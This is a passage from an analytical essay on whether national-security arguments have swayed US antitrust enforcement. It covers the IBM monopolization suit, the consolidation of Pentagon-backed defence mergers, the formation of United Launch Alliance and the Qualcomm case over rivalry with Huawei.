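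The Justice Department's *United States' Memorandum on the 1969 Case* (1995) sets out the charges against IBM. The company allegedly gave software away to protect its share of the hardware market. It was also accused of building "fighting machines" for markets where rivals were gaining ground, and of expecting unusually little profit on them. Finally, it allegedly announced products it had reason to think it could not deliver on time, so that customers would wait for them instead of buying from a competitor.

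The government asked for divestiture. IBM had been under a consent decree since 25 January 1956, the day after Judge Meaney approved AT&T's. IBM's decree required it to offer its machines for sale as well as for lease, and to license its patents. *IBM* (1974), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, observed that the company seemed to treat these rules as "minor annoyances" and kept growing.

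The trial began in 1975 and lasted six years. Tim Wu, a law professor who later advised President Biden on competition policy, writes in *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow* (2020) that the government's case filled 104,000 pages of transcript and that IBM called 856 witnesses. One government witness testified for more than six months. Wu defends the suit's effects but not how the Justice Department and Judge David Edelstein ran it.

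The government also lost some of its best material. Control Data, a supercomputer maker, had sued IBM in 1968 and compiled a large database of IBM's alleged abuses, which the Justice Department hoped to use. When Control Data settled in 1973, it gave the database to IBM, which destroyed it.

### Why Baxter dropped it

Baxter called the suit "without merit". He told reporters that IBM had won its large market share legally, and that the evidence of unlawful practices since then was "very, very weak". According to *U.S. Antitrust's Greatest Misses* (Melugin 2021), a paper for a free-market think tank, Baxter thought the evidence was too poor even to extract a settlement.

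Baxter did not say that foreign competition had ended IBM's dominance. "It would not be impossible to say that IBM has a monopoly position", he said, though he called the question debatable. The Justice Department quoted these remarks in 1995 while resisting IBM's request to end the 1956 decree. It therefore had a reason to choose them, but they come from a transcript of the press conference. Baxter had also refused to end that decree in 1982. According to the Justice Department (1996), the government did not agree until 1996 to phase out the rest of it over five years.

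Baxter's explanation did not mention Japan or defence. He may have had an unstated motive, but he had spent the previous year resisting Weinberger's national security plea and Baldrige's trade plea in the AT&T case, so he was unlikely to accept either argument for IBM. No judge tested his reasons. Edelstein wanted to examine the dismissal, but an appeal court ruled later in 1982 that Tunney Act review covers settlements and not outright dismissals, and told him to close the case.

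### What IBM said about the national interest

Laskai and Foster write that "forceful rhetoric from IBM" about harm to the national interest failed to sway antitrust enforcers. They quote no letter, speech or filing, and do not say when or to whom IBM made the argument. Their footnote cites one page of *Antitrust at the Water's Edge*, a 2003 law review article by Bruce Khula, rather than an IBM document.

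It is unclear whether the sentence refers to the suit the government brought against IBM in 1952 or the one it brought in 1969. The sentence appears between the United Fruit case and the AT&T decree of 1956, which fits the 1952 suit at least as well as the later one. If IBM made the argument, it did not prevail in either suit. IBM gave the government almost everything it asked for in 1956, and the government pursued the 1969 suit for thirteen years.

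IBM could have argued that it was important to national defence, since it built the computers for SAGE, the air defence network. But the histories of the case by Wu, Melugin and the economist Richard Langlois mention no such argument, and no intervention by a Defense Secretary like those of 1953 and 1981.

Japan entered the trial record as evidence about the market, not as a national-interest reason to spare IBM. *US vs IBM Exhibit 14971* (1980), a history of the industry that IBM's economists prepared for the trial, devotes about eight of its more than 1,270 pages to Japanese manufacturers, then covers Siemens, ICL and Nixdorf in Europe. This was a legitimate use of foreign competition, because the government had to prove monopoly power, and counting the sales of rivals that could win IBM's customers, such as Fujitsu, made that harder.

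Some of IBM's critics appealed to the national interest in arguing against the company. A contributor to *The IBM Problem*, a trade-press forum from the years after RCA stopped making computers in 1971, wrote that IBM's dominance endangered the nation as well as the industry. Thurman Arnold had made a similar argument about metals in 1941.

Fear of Japanese competition had more effect in Congress than in the IBM case. As Laskai and Foster recount, Congress loosened antitrust law for exporters in 1982, with little result. Two years later it passed the National Cooperative Research Act, which made joint research between competitors legally safer. The Act cleared the way for SEMATECH, a consortium of American chip makers that the Defense Department helped to fund. The arguments for these measures were coordination claims, and they concerned chips and exports more than mainframes.

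### What happened to the Japanese mainframe makers

The concern about Japan was reasonable at the time. In 1960 the Japanese government had made IBM license its patents to local manufacturers as a condition of producing in Japan. In the early 1970s it organised the six main Japanese computer companies into pairs to match IBM's next machines. Fujitsu passed IBM in computer sales within Japan in 1979. Fujitsu and Hitachi also built mainframes that ran IBM's software, and sold them in the United States through American partners.

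The Japanese mainframe makers never took the lead outside Japan. Their strategy depended on copying IBM's designs closely. In June 1982, five months after the dismissal of the antitrust case against IBM, the FBI arrested people working for Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric over the purchase of stolen IBM secrets. Hitachi pleaded guilty the next year. By 2000 Hitachi and Amdahl, Fujitsu's American subsidiary, were giving up selling IBM-compatible mainframes in the United States. Fujitsu plans to stop selling mainframes around 2030, while IBM still makes them.

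The United States kept its lead in mainframes with IBM intact, as the argument from scale would predict. But nobody knows whether two or three smaller IBMs would have done worse against Fujitsu, and much of the Japanese makers' trouble came from cheap computers built around microprocessors, which also hurt IBM.

IBM's record after avoiding a breakup was uneven. At the end of 1984 it was the most valuable company in the world, worth $79 billion, but between 1991 and 1993 it lost about $16 billion. Its chairman, John Akers, began dividing it into largely independent businesses, a milder version of what the government had wanted. His successor, Louis Gerstner, reversed the plan in 1993. In 2005 IBM sold its personal computer business to Lenovo, a Chinese company.

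By then Microsoft and Intel set the standards for personal computers. A year after the suit was filed, Intel was a year old and Microsoft did not yet exist. Protecting IBM for the sake of American leadership would have protected the wrong company for the next stage of the industry, though IBM helped lay the groundwork for it. IBM's System/360, a family of compatible machines announced in 1964, gave independent programmers a common platform to write for.

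Langlois (2024), in *Memes and Myths of Antitrust*, points to the 1958 decree against RCA as another way antitrust may have helped Japanese firms. The decree made RCA put its patents into a pool that American firms could use free if they contributed some of their own. It did not require RCA to license foreign firms, but RCA could still charge royalties abroad, so it licensed there aggressively. By 1960 Japan supplied about 80 per cent of RCA's royalty income, and as many as 82 Japanese electronics firms held its licences. This is better evidence than anything in the IBM case that an antitrust remedy strengthened Japanese competitors, but the remedy regulated RCA's conduct and did not break up the company.

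### The decision to sell software separately

Wu argues that the suit helped create the new industries because a company on trial for monopolization will avoid conduct that might strengthen the case against it, which leaves room for other companies. He borrows Arnold's image of a "policeman at the elbow" to describe this effect.

The clearest example is unbundling, IBM's decision to sell software separately from its machines. In the 1960s the price of IBM's hardware included software that its programmers wrote for customers, so a company that sold only programs had to compete with something that looked free. IBM's general counsel, Burke Marshall, thought the practice plainly illegal. Late in 1968 IBM's chief executive, Thomas Watson Jr., decided to end it, hoping to avoid a suit. IBM announced the change on 6 December, six weeks before Clark signed the complaint, and on 23 June 1969 it offered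 seventeen programs for separate lease.

Melugin doubts that fear of the government drove the decision. She says there is no hard evidence that it did, and points out that the cost of IBM's software support was rising fast. But Watson's autobiography describes the lawyers' warning, and Langlois, who disagrees with Wu about almost everything else, accepts that the threat of prosecution clearly played a role.

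Langlois objects that unbundling would have happened anyway. Other manufacturers had begun to sell equipment that plugged into IBM's machines and ran IBM's software. Because IBM included software with its hardware at no extra charge, it could not charge for the software when customers bought the hardware elsewhere. Watts Humphrey, a senior IBM engineer involved in the decision, wrote that management wanted unbundling "for competitive reasons as well as to prevent an antitrust suit". He also called the 1956 decree the "initial trigger", so the decree, supposedly a minor annoyance, may have had a delayed effect.

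The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Wu says the case hastened unbundling but admits that software might have separated from hardware without it, and Langlois allows that the threat of a suit may have sped things up. Neither can say by how many years. The gain also came slowly. In 1987, American sales of packaged software were $5.9 billion, about a tenth of IBM's revenue. Since IBM decided to unbundle before the government sued, its decision is evidence that a credible threat can work. It is weak evidence for the value of the thirteen years of litigation that followed, unless, as Wu believes, the pending case kept IBM from bundling again.

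### The personal computer

IBM introduced its personal computer in August 1981. It bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, and its contract let Microsoft sell the system to anyone else. Other manufacturers copied the rest of the machine, and by 1986 they were selling more than half of IBM-compatible computers.

Wu asks why the most powerful company in the industry signed such a contract. IBM bought parts from outsiders to save time, but an exclusive licence would have been no slower. Wu cites Joseph Porac, who studied the deal and attributed it mainly to IBM's bad experiences developing operating systems and to its "antitrust phobia", a reluctance to control small companies that might become competitors. Yet Wu also reports that IBM had offered to buy a rival operating system, CP/M, outright, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of owning one.

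Langlois thinks IBM simply didn't see what it was giving away. Few people in 1980 expected a hobbyists' machine to threaten the mainframe. He adds that the personal computer appeared just as IBM was savouring its victory over the government, but IBM signed with Microsoft in November 1980, during the trial and fourteen months before Baxter dropped the case. His other example, IBM's purchase of 12 per cent of Intel for $250 million, dates from late 1982, after the case had ended.

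Wu's account also fits the dates poorly. In 1986 Bill Gates offered IBM 10 per cent of Microsoft, and IBM declined, reportedly because it did not want to seem to be throwing its weight around. The 1956 decree still applied and executives remembered the suit, but it had ended four years earlier, so a pending case can't explain the refusal. Fear of the government also doesn't explain why IBM brought out the PS/2 in 1987, an incompatible new line that customers avoided. Langlois attributes that mistake to the mainframe divisions, which wanted the smaller machines to fit their own plans, and his explanation is the better one here.

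### What the suit cost IBM

The suit did change IBM's day-to-day behaviour. IBM's conduct guidelines of 1975 told employees to avoid even the appearance of a violation. In one example, a team had code-named a program CRUSH, for "Calculating Regressions Under Standard Hypotheses". The guidelines criticised the name because the program would compete with a small software company's product, and that company might misread it. Executives could not discuss market share at meetings, according to the reporter Paul Carroll, whom Wu quotes, and developers could not buy a competitor's machine to see what was in it.

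Melugin argues that this raised prices for IBM's customers. A company that expects the government to cut its market share has less reason to keep prices low for the sake of future sales, so it raises them and takes the profit now. The reasoning is sound in theory, but she offers no price data to show that IBM did this.

If IBM did charge more or compete less hard because of the suit, Japanese firms would have gained along with American start-ups. Wu's argument and the scale claim share the premise that the suit held IBM back but differ on who benefited. In software and personal computers, the companies that gained were overwhelmingly American. In mainframes, Fujitsu and Hitachi did advance during the trial, but they also had subsidies, a protected home market and IBM's published designs to work from, and no one has separated the lawsuit's effect from the effects of these advantages.

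## Defence mergers from 1992 to the rocket-launch monopoly

When two makers of tanks, missiles or military rockets merge, the Defense Department is usually their main customer and pays the higher prices if the merger turns out badly. Its support is therefore better evidence for the security argument than the companies' own claims. But the Department also decides how many suppliers to keep in business, and after the Cold War it wanted fewer. In the defence mergers that followed, the security argument succeeded when the Department officially backed it and failed otherwise.

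### Tank ammunition

Alliant Techsystems and Olin were the only American makers of 120-millimetre ammunition for the Army's Abrams tanks. The Army's ammunition budget halved between 1991 and 1993, and the Army decided to keep only one supplier from 1994. It planned to choose that supplier through competitive bidding for a five-year contract for training rounds. In August 1992 the two companies agreed to merge their ammunition businesses instead. The merger would still have left the Army with one supplier, but without competitive bidding, and the FTC asked a court to stop it.

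Each company also made an advanced combat round that the other did not. If they competed, the winner would have to learn to produce the loser's round, and the companies warned that tank crews might run short of ammunition if a war began in the meantime. Colonel Franklin Hartline, who managed the Army's tank ammunition, told the judge there was some risk of this, but added, "I'm not saying it's a matter of lives will be lost."

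The rest of the evidence made the risk look small. In *FTC v. Alliant Techsystems Inc* (Oberdorfer, 1992), the companies said that sharing the technology could delay production by 12 to 14 months. But an Army engineer who oversaw the ammunition thought Olin could take over Alliant's round in six to nine months for less than $1 million, and that Alliant could take over Olin's almost at once. The firms that made the most critical parts were willing to supply either company. If the Army was still worried, it could keep both companies producing combat rounds for $3 million to $4 million a year, or buy from the German firm Rheinmetall, as it had during the Gulf War. The merger, by contrast, would probably have added between $25 million and $115 million to the price of the training contract.

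Hartline and a senior Army official personally preferred the merger, but the Army stayed officially neutral and Judge Oberdorfer blocked the deal. In *Competition Policy Retrospective* (2020), William Kovacic, a law professor who later became an FTC commissioner, attributes that neutrality to the Pentagon's leaders, who were in talks with the FTC and told the official to give only faint support. Kovacic suspects that Oberdorfer would have allowed the merger if the Pentagon had clearly endorsed it.

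The companies abandoned the deal. The predicted shortage did not occur, and the Army's plan for a single supplier did not last. General Dynamics eventually acquired Olin's business, and in the 2000s the Army was still buying 120-millimetre rounds from both General Dynamics and Alliant.

### The dinner of 1993 and the payments to merge

In 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, invited the heads of the largest defence contractors to dinner at the Pentagon. Perry told them that the shrinking budget could not support them all and that the government would let some go under. Norman Augustine, who ran Martin Marietta, called the dinner the "Last Supper". His company merged with Lockheed within two years.

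In July 1993 the Pentagon also announced that it would reimburse merging contractors for closing plants, laying off workers and moving equipment. The payments applied to contracts whose price depended on the contractor's costs. The Pentagon would pay only if one of its officials expected the merger to lower the Department's overall costs or to preserve a critical capability.

Congress worried that taxpayers were paying companies to merge. In 1994 it required a senior official to certify, based on audited cost data, that the savings should exceed the payments. In 1996 it required projected savings of at least twice the payments, unless the merger preserved a critical capability.

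GAO's *Defense Industry* (1998) compared the forecasts for seven of these mergers with the results. The Pentagon had expected to save a net $3.3 billion between 1993 and 2000, more than two thirds of it from the merger of Lockheed and Martin Marietta. By the end of 1997 it estimated that it had saved about $2.1 billion, or 64 per cent of the forecast, which was roughly on schedule with about three years left.

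But the Pentagon had calculated its reported savings in much the same way as its forecasts, and GAO found that some of the savings would have happened without a merger. Lockheed credited the merger with cutting 1,153 support jobs at its missile and space business in 1995, although it had already forecast a cut of 849 jobs there. GAO thought this might have overstated that year's savings by $170 million. Lockheed also counted $489 million in savings from better business practices, some of which it had begun or planned before the merger.

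GAO was confident that the mergers had cut the contractors' operating costs by hundreds of millions of dollars, but it could not tell how much of the savings reached the Pentagon in lower prices. The Navy, for instance, bought 25 pieces of test equipment from one business before Martin Marietta took it over and 25 more afterwards. The unit price fell from $1,270,524 to $1,246,230, but neither GAO nor the company could say how much of the drop came from the merger and how much from experience in making the equipment.

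Contractors certainly kept some of the savings. After announcing a merger, companies took an average of 21 months to start basing their prices on their lower costs. During those months the Pentagon awarded more than 600 fixed-price contracts or modifications, worth about $3.9 billion, and rarely included a clause that let it reopen the price. One howitzer contract did include the clause, and the Pentagon recovered $1.8 million of the $48.5 million price.

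These GAO audits compared the merged companies' costs before and after restructuring. They also left out the main cost of a merger, the difference between the prices the merged companies charged and the prices rivals would have bid. In the Alliant case, estimates of that difference ran from 5 to 23 per cent.

Workers bore a further cost. According to GAO's *Defense Industry Restructuring* (1998), the seven combinations eliminated about 18,000 jobs.

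### How the Pentagon learned to speak with one voice

The Army's muddled testimony in the Alliant case led the Pentagon to ask the Defense Science Board for advice. The Board's 1994 report concluded that competition among weapons makers differs from competition in other industries, but that the ordinary merger guidelines were flexible enough to allow for this. It recommended that the Pentagon work with the antitrust agencies from early in a review and present its views as an antitrust analysis supported by data.

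The Pentagon set up an office to deal with the antitrust agencies, and in 1996 it issued Directive 5000.62, which governs its merger reviews. When the FTC or the Justice Department tells the Pentagon about a merger, the Pentagon collects opinions from its own offices, which often disagree, and settles on one position. The review covers national security and the industrial base as well as competition and innovation, according to the *DoD Statement on Proposed Lockheed Martin and Aerojet Rocketdyne Merger*.

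Under the new system, the Justice Department sued in March 1998 to stop Lockheed Martin from buying Northrop Grumman, which would have combined two of the main makers of defence electronics. According to Kovacic, some people in the Pentagon favoured the deal, but the Pentagon officially supported the suit and was ready to testify. A Justice Department official said the main concern was innovation, because losing it could lead to soldiers' deaths. The companies abandoned the deal that July. In 2001 the Pentagon also supported a suit against General Dynamics' purchase of Newport News Shipbuilding, which would have left the country with only one builder of nuclear submarines.

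The Pentagon's support could also save a merger that created a monopoly. In 2013 GenCorp, which owned the rocket-engine maker Aerojet, bought its rival Rocketdyne. The FTC found that the purchase would give GenCorp a monopoly in one type of engine for missile interceptors, but did not challenge the deal, mainly because the Pentagon wanted it, as SpaceNews reported.

Kovacic says the Pentagon's view is usually decisive because neither antitrust agency wants to face the Pentagon in court. In some cases the agencies therefore have to persuade it instead of threatening to sue.

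### What the consolidation left

In February 2022 the Pentagon published a count of its remaining suppliers. It had 51 prime contractors for aerospace and defence in the early 1990s and five by 2022. The number of companies making each type of weapon also fell:

| Type of weapon | Suppliers in 1990 | Suppliers in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 2 |
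| Satellites | 8 | 4 |
| Expendable launch vehicles (rockets) | 6 | 2 |
| Tactical wheeled vehicles | 6 | 3 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 1 |

Most of this decline had happened by 1998. Falling budgets would have closed some of these businesses without any mergers, so the table measures the industry's consolidation but not how much of it the dinner or the payments caused. In 1993 Pentagon leaders saw too many suppliers as the problem, but the department's 2022 report treated the lack of competition as a risk to national security.

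The Pentagon's doubts about mergers had begun by 2015, when Lockheed Martin bought the helicopter maker Sikorsky. The two companies made different products, so the antitrust agencies had little reason to object. Frank Kendall, the under secretary in charge of buying weapons, worried about the power that came with Lockheed's size. He wrote that large contractors "are not hesitant to use this power for corporate advantage", and he asked for a law that would let the Pentagon itself approve or block defence mergers on security grounds.

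The FTC and the Justice Department replied with a joint statement in April 2016. According to a summary in Inside Government Contracts (2016), they argued that they already protected national security by protecting competition, which gave the armed forces several sources of supply and better technology. The Pentagon withdrew its request, according to an analysis on the legal site JD Supra. The security argument had, unusually, favoured blocking mergers, but it did not change the law.

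The next major case was Lockheed Martin's attempt to buy Aerojet Rocketdyne, which the Pentagon's support had helped to create in 2013. Aerojet Rocketdyne sold rocket engines to both Lockheed and its competitors. Lockheed agreed to buy it for $4.4 billion in December 2020. The FTC sued in January 2022, alleging that Lockheed would use its control of the engines to harm those competitors, and Lockheed abandoned the deal in February. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the suit was the FTC's first against a defence merger since Alliant. L3Harris, a smaller contractor, bought Aerojet Rocketdyne in 2023 without a challenge.

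As of 2026 the Pentagon still cannot veto defence mergers, but it has great influence over them. A congressional staffer complained to The Intercept (2023) that former Pentagon officials use their old relationships in the department to promote companies' deals.

The FTC may also be relaxing an older settlement. When Northrop Grumman bought Orbital ATK in 2018, the FTC made it sell solid rocket motors to its competitors on equal terms. Under Andrew Ferguson, its current chairman, the FTC has asked for public comment on ending that order. In *FTC and Solid Rocket Motors*, a commentary for the Lexington Institute think tank, Grant calls the order outdated red tape and says ending it would help national defence.

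### The case for a single launch company

By 2005 Boeing and Lockheed Martin were the only companies that launched medium and heavy satellites for the American government. Boeing used the Delta IV rocket and Lockheed the Atlas V. Both had expected to spread their costs over many commercial launches, but that market had collapsed.

In 2003 Lockheed sued Boeing, alleging among other things that Boeing had monopolised government launches. In May 2005 the two companies announced that they would suspend the litigation and combine their rocket businesses in a joint venture, United Launch Alliance (ULA), which would have a monopoly on those launches.

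The Department of Defense (2006) argued for the venture in an August letter to the FTC, signed by Kenneth Krieg, Kendall's predecessor as head of weapons buying. Its reasoning went as follows:

- American forces could not fight without satellites. Less than 1 per cent of the munitions they used in Vietnam were precision-guided, compared with more than 67 per cent in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.
- A rocket that fails stays on the ground for seven months on average while engineers find the cause, so the country needed two kinds of rocket.
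- Teams that launch more often fail less often, as records of older Delta and Atlas rockets from 1973 to 2003 showed. Boeing's and Lockheed's teams each launched so rarely that their expected failure rate was "statistically unacceptable".
- A single workforce that built and launched both rockets would get more practice, and the country would keep its two kinds of rocket.

This resembles an integration claim, except that the capability would come from joining two companies instead of keeping one whole. Krieg's argument was much better than the one in Charles Wilson's 1953 letter about the Bell System, because he gave a mechanism, cited data and conceded a great deal. On the most negative view, he wrote, ULA would "almost certainly" harm competition, raise prices in the long run and reduce innovation. He did not think the $100 million to $150 million a year in savings that the companies had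 promised justified the loss of competition, so he relied only on the reliability argument.

He also explained why the Pentagon had opposed the submarine merger in 2001. He wrote that more frequent launches would make rockets more reliable, but that combining the shipyards would not have had the same effect on a critical factor in shipbuilding.

Krieg expected the Pentagon to contain the damage by demanding audited cost data from ULA, rewarding it for efficiency and giving new American competitors a chance to qualify every year.

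### Why the FTC agreed

FTC commissioners approved the venture 5–0 in October 2006. They alleged that ULA would break the antitrust laws by combining the only two competitors, but the consent order did not try to restore the lost competition, because the Pentagon had concluded that the security benefits outweighed the loss. The order addressed only side effects, requiring ULA to treat all satellite makers equally, Boeing's and Lockheed's satellite businesses to consider other companies' rockets, and all three companies to protect confidential information from rivals.

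*Statement of Commissioner William E. Kovacic* (Kovacic, 2007) gave the reasoning of three commissioners. They would normally presume that the Pentagon should have at least two suppliers of every weapon, but here there were too few launches to keep two teams proficient. A final competition to pick one survivor was impossible because presidential policy required both rockets. Kovacic treated security as a question of quality, not as a separate interest that outweighed competition, which kept the decision within the ordinary antitrust analysis that *Professional Engineers* requires.

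Looking back in 2020, Kovacic was franker about the pressure on the commissioners, who doubted that a judge would prefer their view of national security to the Pentagon's. Even if they had won, the Pentagon might have obtained a change in policy and given all its business to one company. He also admitted that the FTC had demanded detailed documents about the merger but never made the companies hand over all of them, so it had less evidence to check their claims. Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour wrote that she "reluctantly" gave the Pentagon the benefit of the doubt.

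Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX had not yet launched a rocket successfully, visited each commissioner during the review. He wanted conditions that would let SpaceX win government contracts, but did not ask the commissioners to block ULA. The FTC publicly predicted that new competitors were unlikely to undo the harm. It privately obtained spoken assurances from the Pentagon and NASA that they would help new companies qualify, but did not include these assurances in the consent order.

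### Whether ULA was more reliable

The main prediction in Krieg's letter proved correct. By Kovacic's count, ULA flew 140 missions without a failure up to July 2020. That count is slightly generous, because in 2007 an Atlas V left a pair of spy satellites in a lower orbit than planned, which the government still classed as a success. ULA first lost a mission on 15 November 2026, almost twenty years after it began (Aviation Week, *ULA's Vulcan Rocket Is Grounded For Third Time*).

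His explanation for it is much less well supported. The two workforces were supposed to become one, but Tory Bruno, who later ran ULA, said the staffs of the two rocket lines "didn't really mix all that much". They kept separate cultures and duplicate managers for years. Kovacic now thinks the FTC should have been more sceptical that such bitter rivals would work well together. He says it is impossible to know whether Boeing and Lockheed would have done as well apart.

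SpaceX's record supports the idea that practice makes rockets reliable. Falcon 9 failures destroyed customers' cargo in 2015 and 2016, but the rocket then flew far more often than any ULA rocket and became very dependable. But SpaceX got its practice by winning commercial customers and launching its own Starlink internet satellites. Krieg's letter had forecast no growth in launches for the life of the programme and assumed that American companies could not compete with foreign ones. SpaceX proved both wrong by charging less.

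### Two rockets and a Russian engine

Krieg's letter did not mention that the Atlas V depended on the Russian-made RD-180 engine. Lockheed had chosen it in the 1990s, when Washington was glad to keep Russian rocket engineers employed. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, a Russian deputy prime minister threatened to stop supplying it for military launches. Congress restricted further purchases, and ULA had to develop a replacement rocket, the Vulcan, with American engines.

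The merger did not create the Atlas's dependence on Russian engines, and Russia kept delivering them until ULA had all it needed. ULA could have launched military satellites without Russia by using the Delta IV, which had American engines but cost more to fly. But the merger left the government relying on one company for both the vulnerable rocket and its backup. If Boeing had remained a competitor, it would have had a strong reason to try to win customers from the Atlas in 2014.

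The country did not keep the two kinds of rocket Krieg had described. ULA stopped selling the Atlas V in 2021 and flew its last Delta IV in 2024, leaving the Vulcan as its only rocket for new orders. *ULA's Vulcan Gets USSF Payloads to Orbit Despite Another SRB Anomaly* (2026) reports that one of the Vulcan's boosters malfunctioned on a Space Force mission in February 2026, although the rocket still delivered its satellites. A similar fault had occurred in 2024. The Space Force then stopped using the Vulcan for national security missions while ULA investigated the 2026 malfunction.

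In 2006 Krieg argued that ULA would make it easier to switch a satellite from one rocket to another, because the government would need only one contract. But when the Space Force had to move six launches off ULA's Vulcan in October 2026, it gave them to a competitor, SpaceX, according to SatNews' *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding* (2026).

### Prices and the arrival of SpaceX

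The harms Krieg conceded also occurred. The watchdog group POGO (2006) had warned him that ULA would reduce competition and "repress innovation". By 2012 the expected cost of the launch programme had risen so far that federal law required the Pentagon to justify continuing it. SpaceX won its first Air Force launch contract at $83 million, about 40 per cent below what ULA had been charging. In 2018 the list price of ULA's basic Atlas V was $109 million, compared with $61 million for SpaceX's Falcon 9.

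Competition from SpaceX brought ULA's prices down more effectively than the Pentagon's oversight had. Once SpaceX could bid, ULA cut the price of the Atlas V by about a third. The earlier price was high partly because ULA had to spread its fixed costs over few launches, so the cut does not show how much Boeing and Lockheed would have charged as separate competitors. They would have had the same problem, perhaps in a worse form.

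SpaceX reached orbit in September 2008, and that year NASA gave it a $1.6 billion contract to carry cargo to the International Space Station. NASA had neither supported nor opposed ULA's formation in 2006, but its willingness to pay for a newcomer's early flights did the most to create the competitor the FTC had hoped for. Kovacic credits NASA as the decisive buyer.

The Pentagon was slower to admit competitors. It awarded ULA a large block of launches without competition, and SpaceX sued the Air Force in 2014. The suit apparently led the Air Force to open more launches to bidding, and SpaceX broke ULA's monopoly in 2016. Krieg had promised an annual opening for new competitors, but it came about a decade late.

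Kovacic concludes that the FTC made a sound judgment, though he acknowledges that he voted for the deal, and his evidence stops in 2020. He also allows that the FTC may have given in because the Pentagon would have got its monopoly anyway. That explanation fits his own account better, because the commissioners did not expect SpaceX to succeed and their order did little to help it.

The Pentagon has since again sought several suppliers. In April 2025 the Space Force divided $13.5 billion of launch contracts among SpaceX, ULA and Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company (Albon, 2025, *Space Force issues $13.5 billion in contracts to 3 launch firms*). In July 2026 it let two start-ups, Impulse Space and Relativity Federal, compete as well (Novelly, 2026, *Space Force adds two startups to military's growing list of national security launch providers*).

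The Space Force has several launch suppliers on contract but does not yet have several working rockets. Blue Origin's New Glenn exploded on the launchpad in May 2026 and has not flown since. The Vulcan failed in November, ten minutes into a flight carrying 40 of Amazon's internet satellites. SpaceX plans to fly the Falcon 9 less and move to its much larger Starship, according to *ULA's Vulcan mishap underscores U.S. "launch crisis"* (Novelly, 2026). The Space Force says it will be able to launch its missions in the coming months, but for now it depends mainly on SpaceX, whose entry ended its dependence on ULA.

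## Qualcomm, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the rivalry with Huawei

While the Pentagon worried about its own suppliers in the defence mergers, American officials in two later antitrust cases worried about Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones, chips and mobile network equipment. They fear that China's government could spy through that equipment, because Chinese law obliges companies to help its intelligence services. In 2019 the Justice Department gave the rivalry with Huawei as its reason for asking a court to pause an order against the chip maker Qualcomm. In 2025 intelligence officials cited the same rivalry to help Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) buy a competitor.

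### How Qualcomm sold its chips and patents

Qualcomm designs modem chips, which connect a phone to a mobile network. It also owns many patents on technology that phones must use to meet industry standards. Before a standards body includes patented technology in a standard, the patent owner has to promise to license it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Qualcomm's licensing business earned $7.7 billion in 2016, more than the combined total for twelve other patent licensors, according to the Northern District of California's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2019).

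The FTC sued Qualcomm in January 2017 over its "no license, no chips" policy, under which the company sold modem chips only to phone makers that had already bought a licence to its patents. The FTC also objected to Qualcomm's refusal to license rival chip makers and to its exclusive supply agreements with Apple.

The theory of harm depended on how Qualcomm charged for its patents. A phone maker typically paid Qualcomm 5 per cent of a phone's price, up to a limit of $20, whoever had made the chip inside. Suppose a phone maker paying $20 would have paid only $12 if it could bargain without fear of losing its supply of Qualcomm chips. The extra $8 raises the cost of using any company's chip, but Qualcomm collects that $8 and can take it off the price of its own chips, while a rival such as MediaTek receives none of it to fund a matching discount.

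After a ten-day trial, Judge Lucy Koh ruled on 21 May 2019 that Qualcomm had broken the Sherman Act. Her order required Qualcomm to sell chips whether or not the buyer held a licence, and to renegotiate licences without threatening anyone's supply. IPWatchdog's *Judge Koh Delivers Qualcomm Brutal Defeat Despite Apple’s Proven Manipulation* (2019) lists the other main terms: Qualcomm had to license rival chip makers, stop exclusive dealing and submit to seven years of monitoring. These were all conduct remedies that left Qualcomm whole, so its supporters in government could not argue that national security depended on keeping the company integrated. They argued about its income instead.

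### The case for protecting Qualcomm's income

Three departments supported Qualcomm's request to suspend the main terms during its appeal. Their argument appears in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States’ Statement of Interest Concerning Qualcomm’s Motion for Partial Stay* (2019), filed on 16 July. Attached were sworn declarations from Ellen Lord, who was in charge of buying weapons for the Pentagon, and Max Everett, the Energy Department's chief information officer. The argument had four steps:

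1. The order would reduce Qualcomm's licence income.
2. Qualcomm would then spend less on research and have less influence over the standards for 5G, the new generation of mobile networks.
3. No other American company could take its place, so Huawei and other Chinese companies would shape the standards and gain ground in chips.
4. Chinese dominance of 5G would expose the United States to espionage, just as its armed forces came to depend on the technology.

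Lord called leadership in 5G standards a "zero-sum game". Everett said the matter was urgent because phone makers were preparing their first 5G models and the standards bodies would settle the more advanced features within two years. Lord added that Qualcomm held classified contracts and that nobody could replace it in 5G in the short term.

The government's argument was close to a scale claim, although it depended more on Qualcomm's revenue than on its size. The government had reasoned similarly in March 2018, when President Trump blocked a hostile bid for Qualcomm by Broadcom, a chip company then based in Singapore. Officials feared that Broadcom would cut Qualcomm's research. A new owner could have ordered that cut, but under Koh's order Qualcomm's managers would still decide how much to spend on research.

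Neither declaration included an estimate of how much income Qualcomm would lose or how much research it would cancel. Lord warned against any measure that "inappropriately" reduced Qualcomm's revenue, but the appeal had to decide whether the reduction was appropriate.

### The Commission's reply

Two days later, the *Opposition of the Federal Trade Commission to Motion for Partial Stay* (2019) argued that Qualcomm could still charge market prices for its chips and fair royalties for its patents. From 2015 to 2017, Qualcomm had spent $16.2 billion on research and $25.6 billion on dividends and share buybacks. The FTC said that nothing in the declarations connected the order to a cut in research. It contrasted them with a 2008 Supreme Court case in which naval officers had explained in concrete terms how an injunction would hamper anti-submarine training. If security required a subsidy for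 Qualcomm, the FTC wrote, "there are proper political channels for pursuing those objectives".

They also cited a speech from that May in which Roger Alford, a senior official in the Justice Department's own Antitrust Division, criticised people who wanted to use antitrust law to support national champions or enhance national security.

The FTC's suggestion that Qualcomm would lose nothing it needed was weak, because the agency's own case was that Qualcomm's royalties were inflated, and a successful order would have lowered them. The spending figures show that Qualcomm could have afforded to keep up its research, but when a company's income falls, its managers may cut research to protect the dividend.

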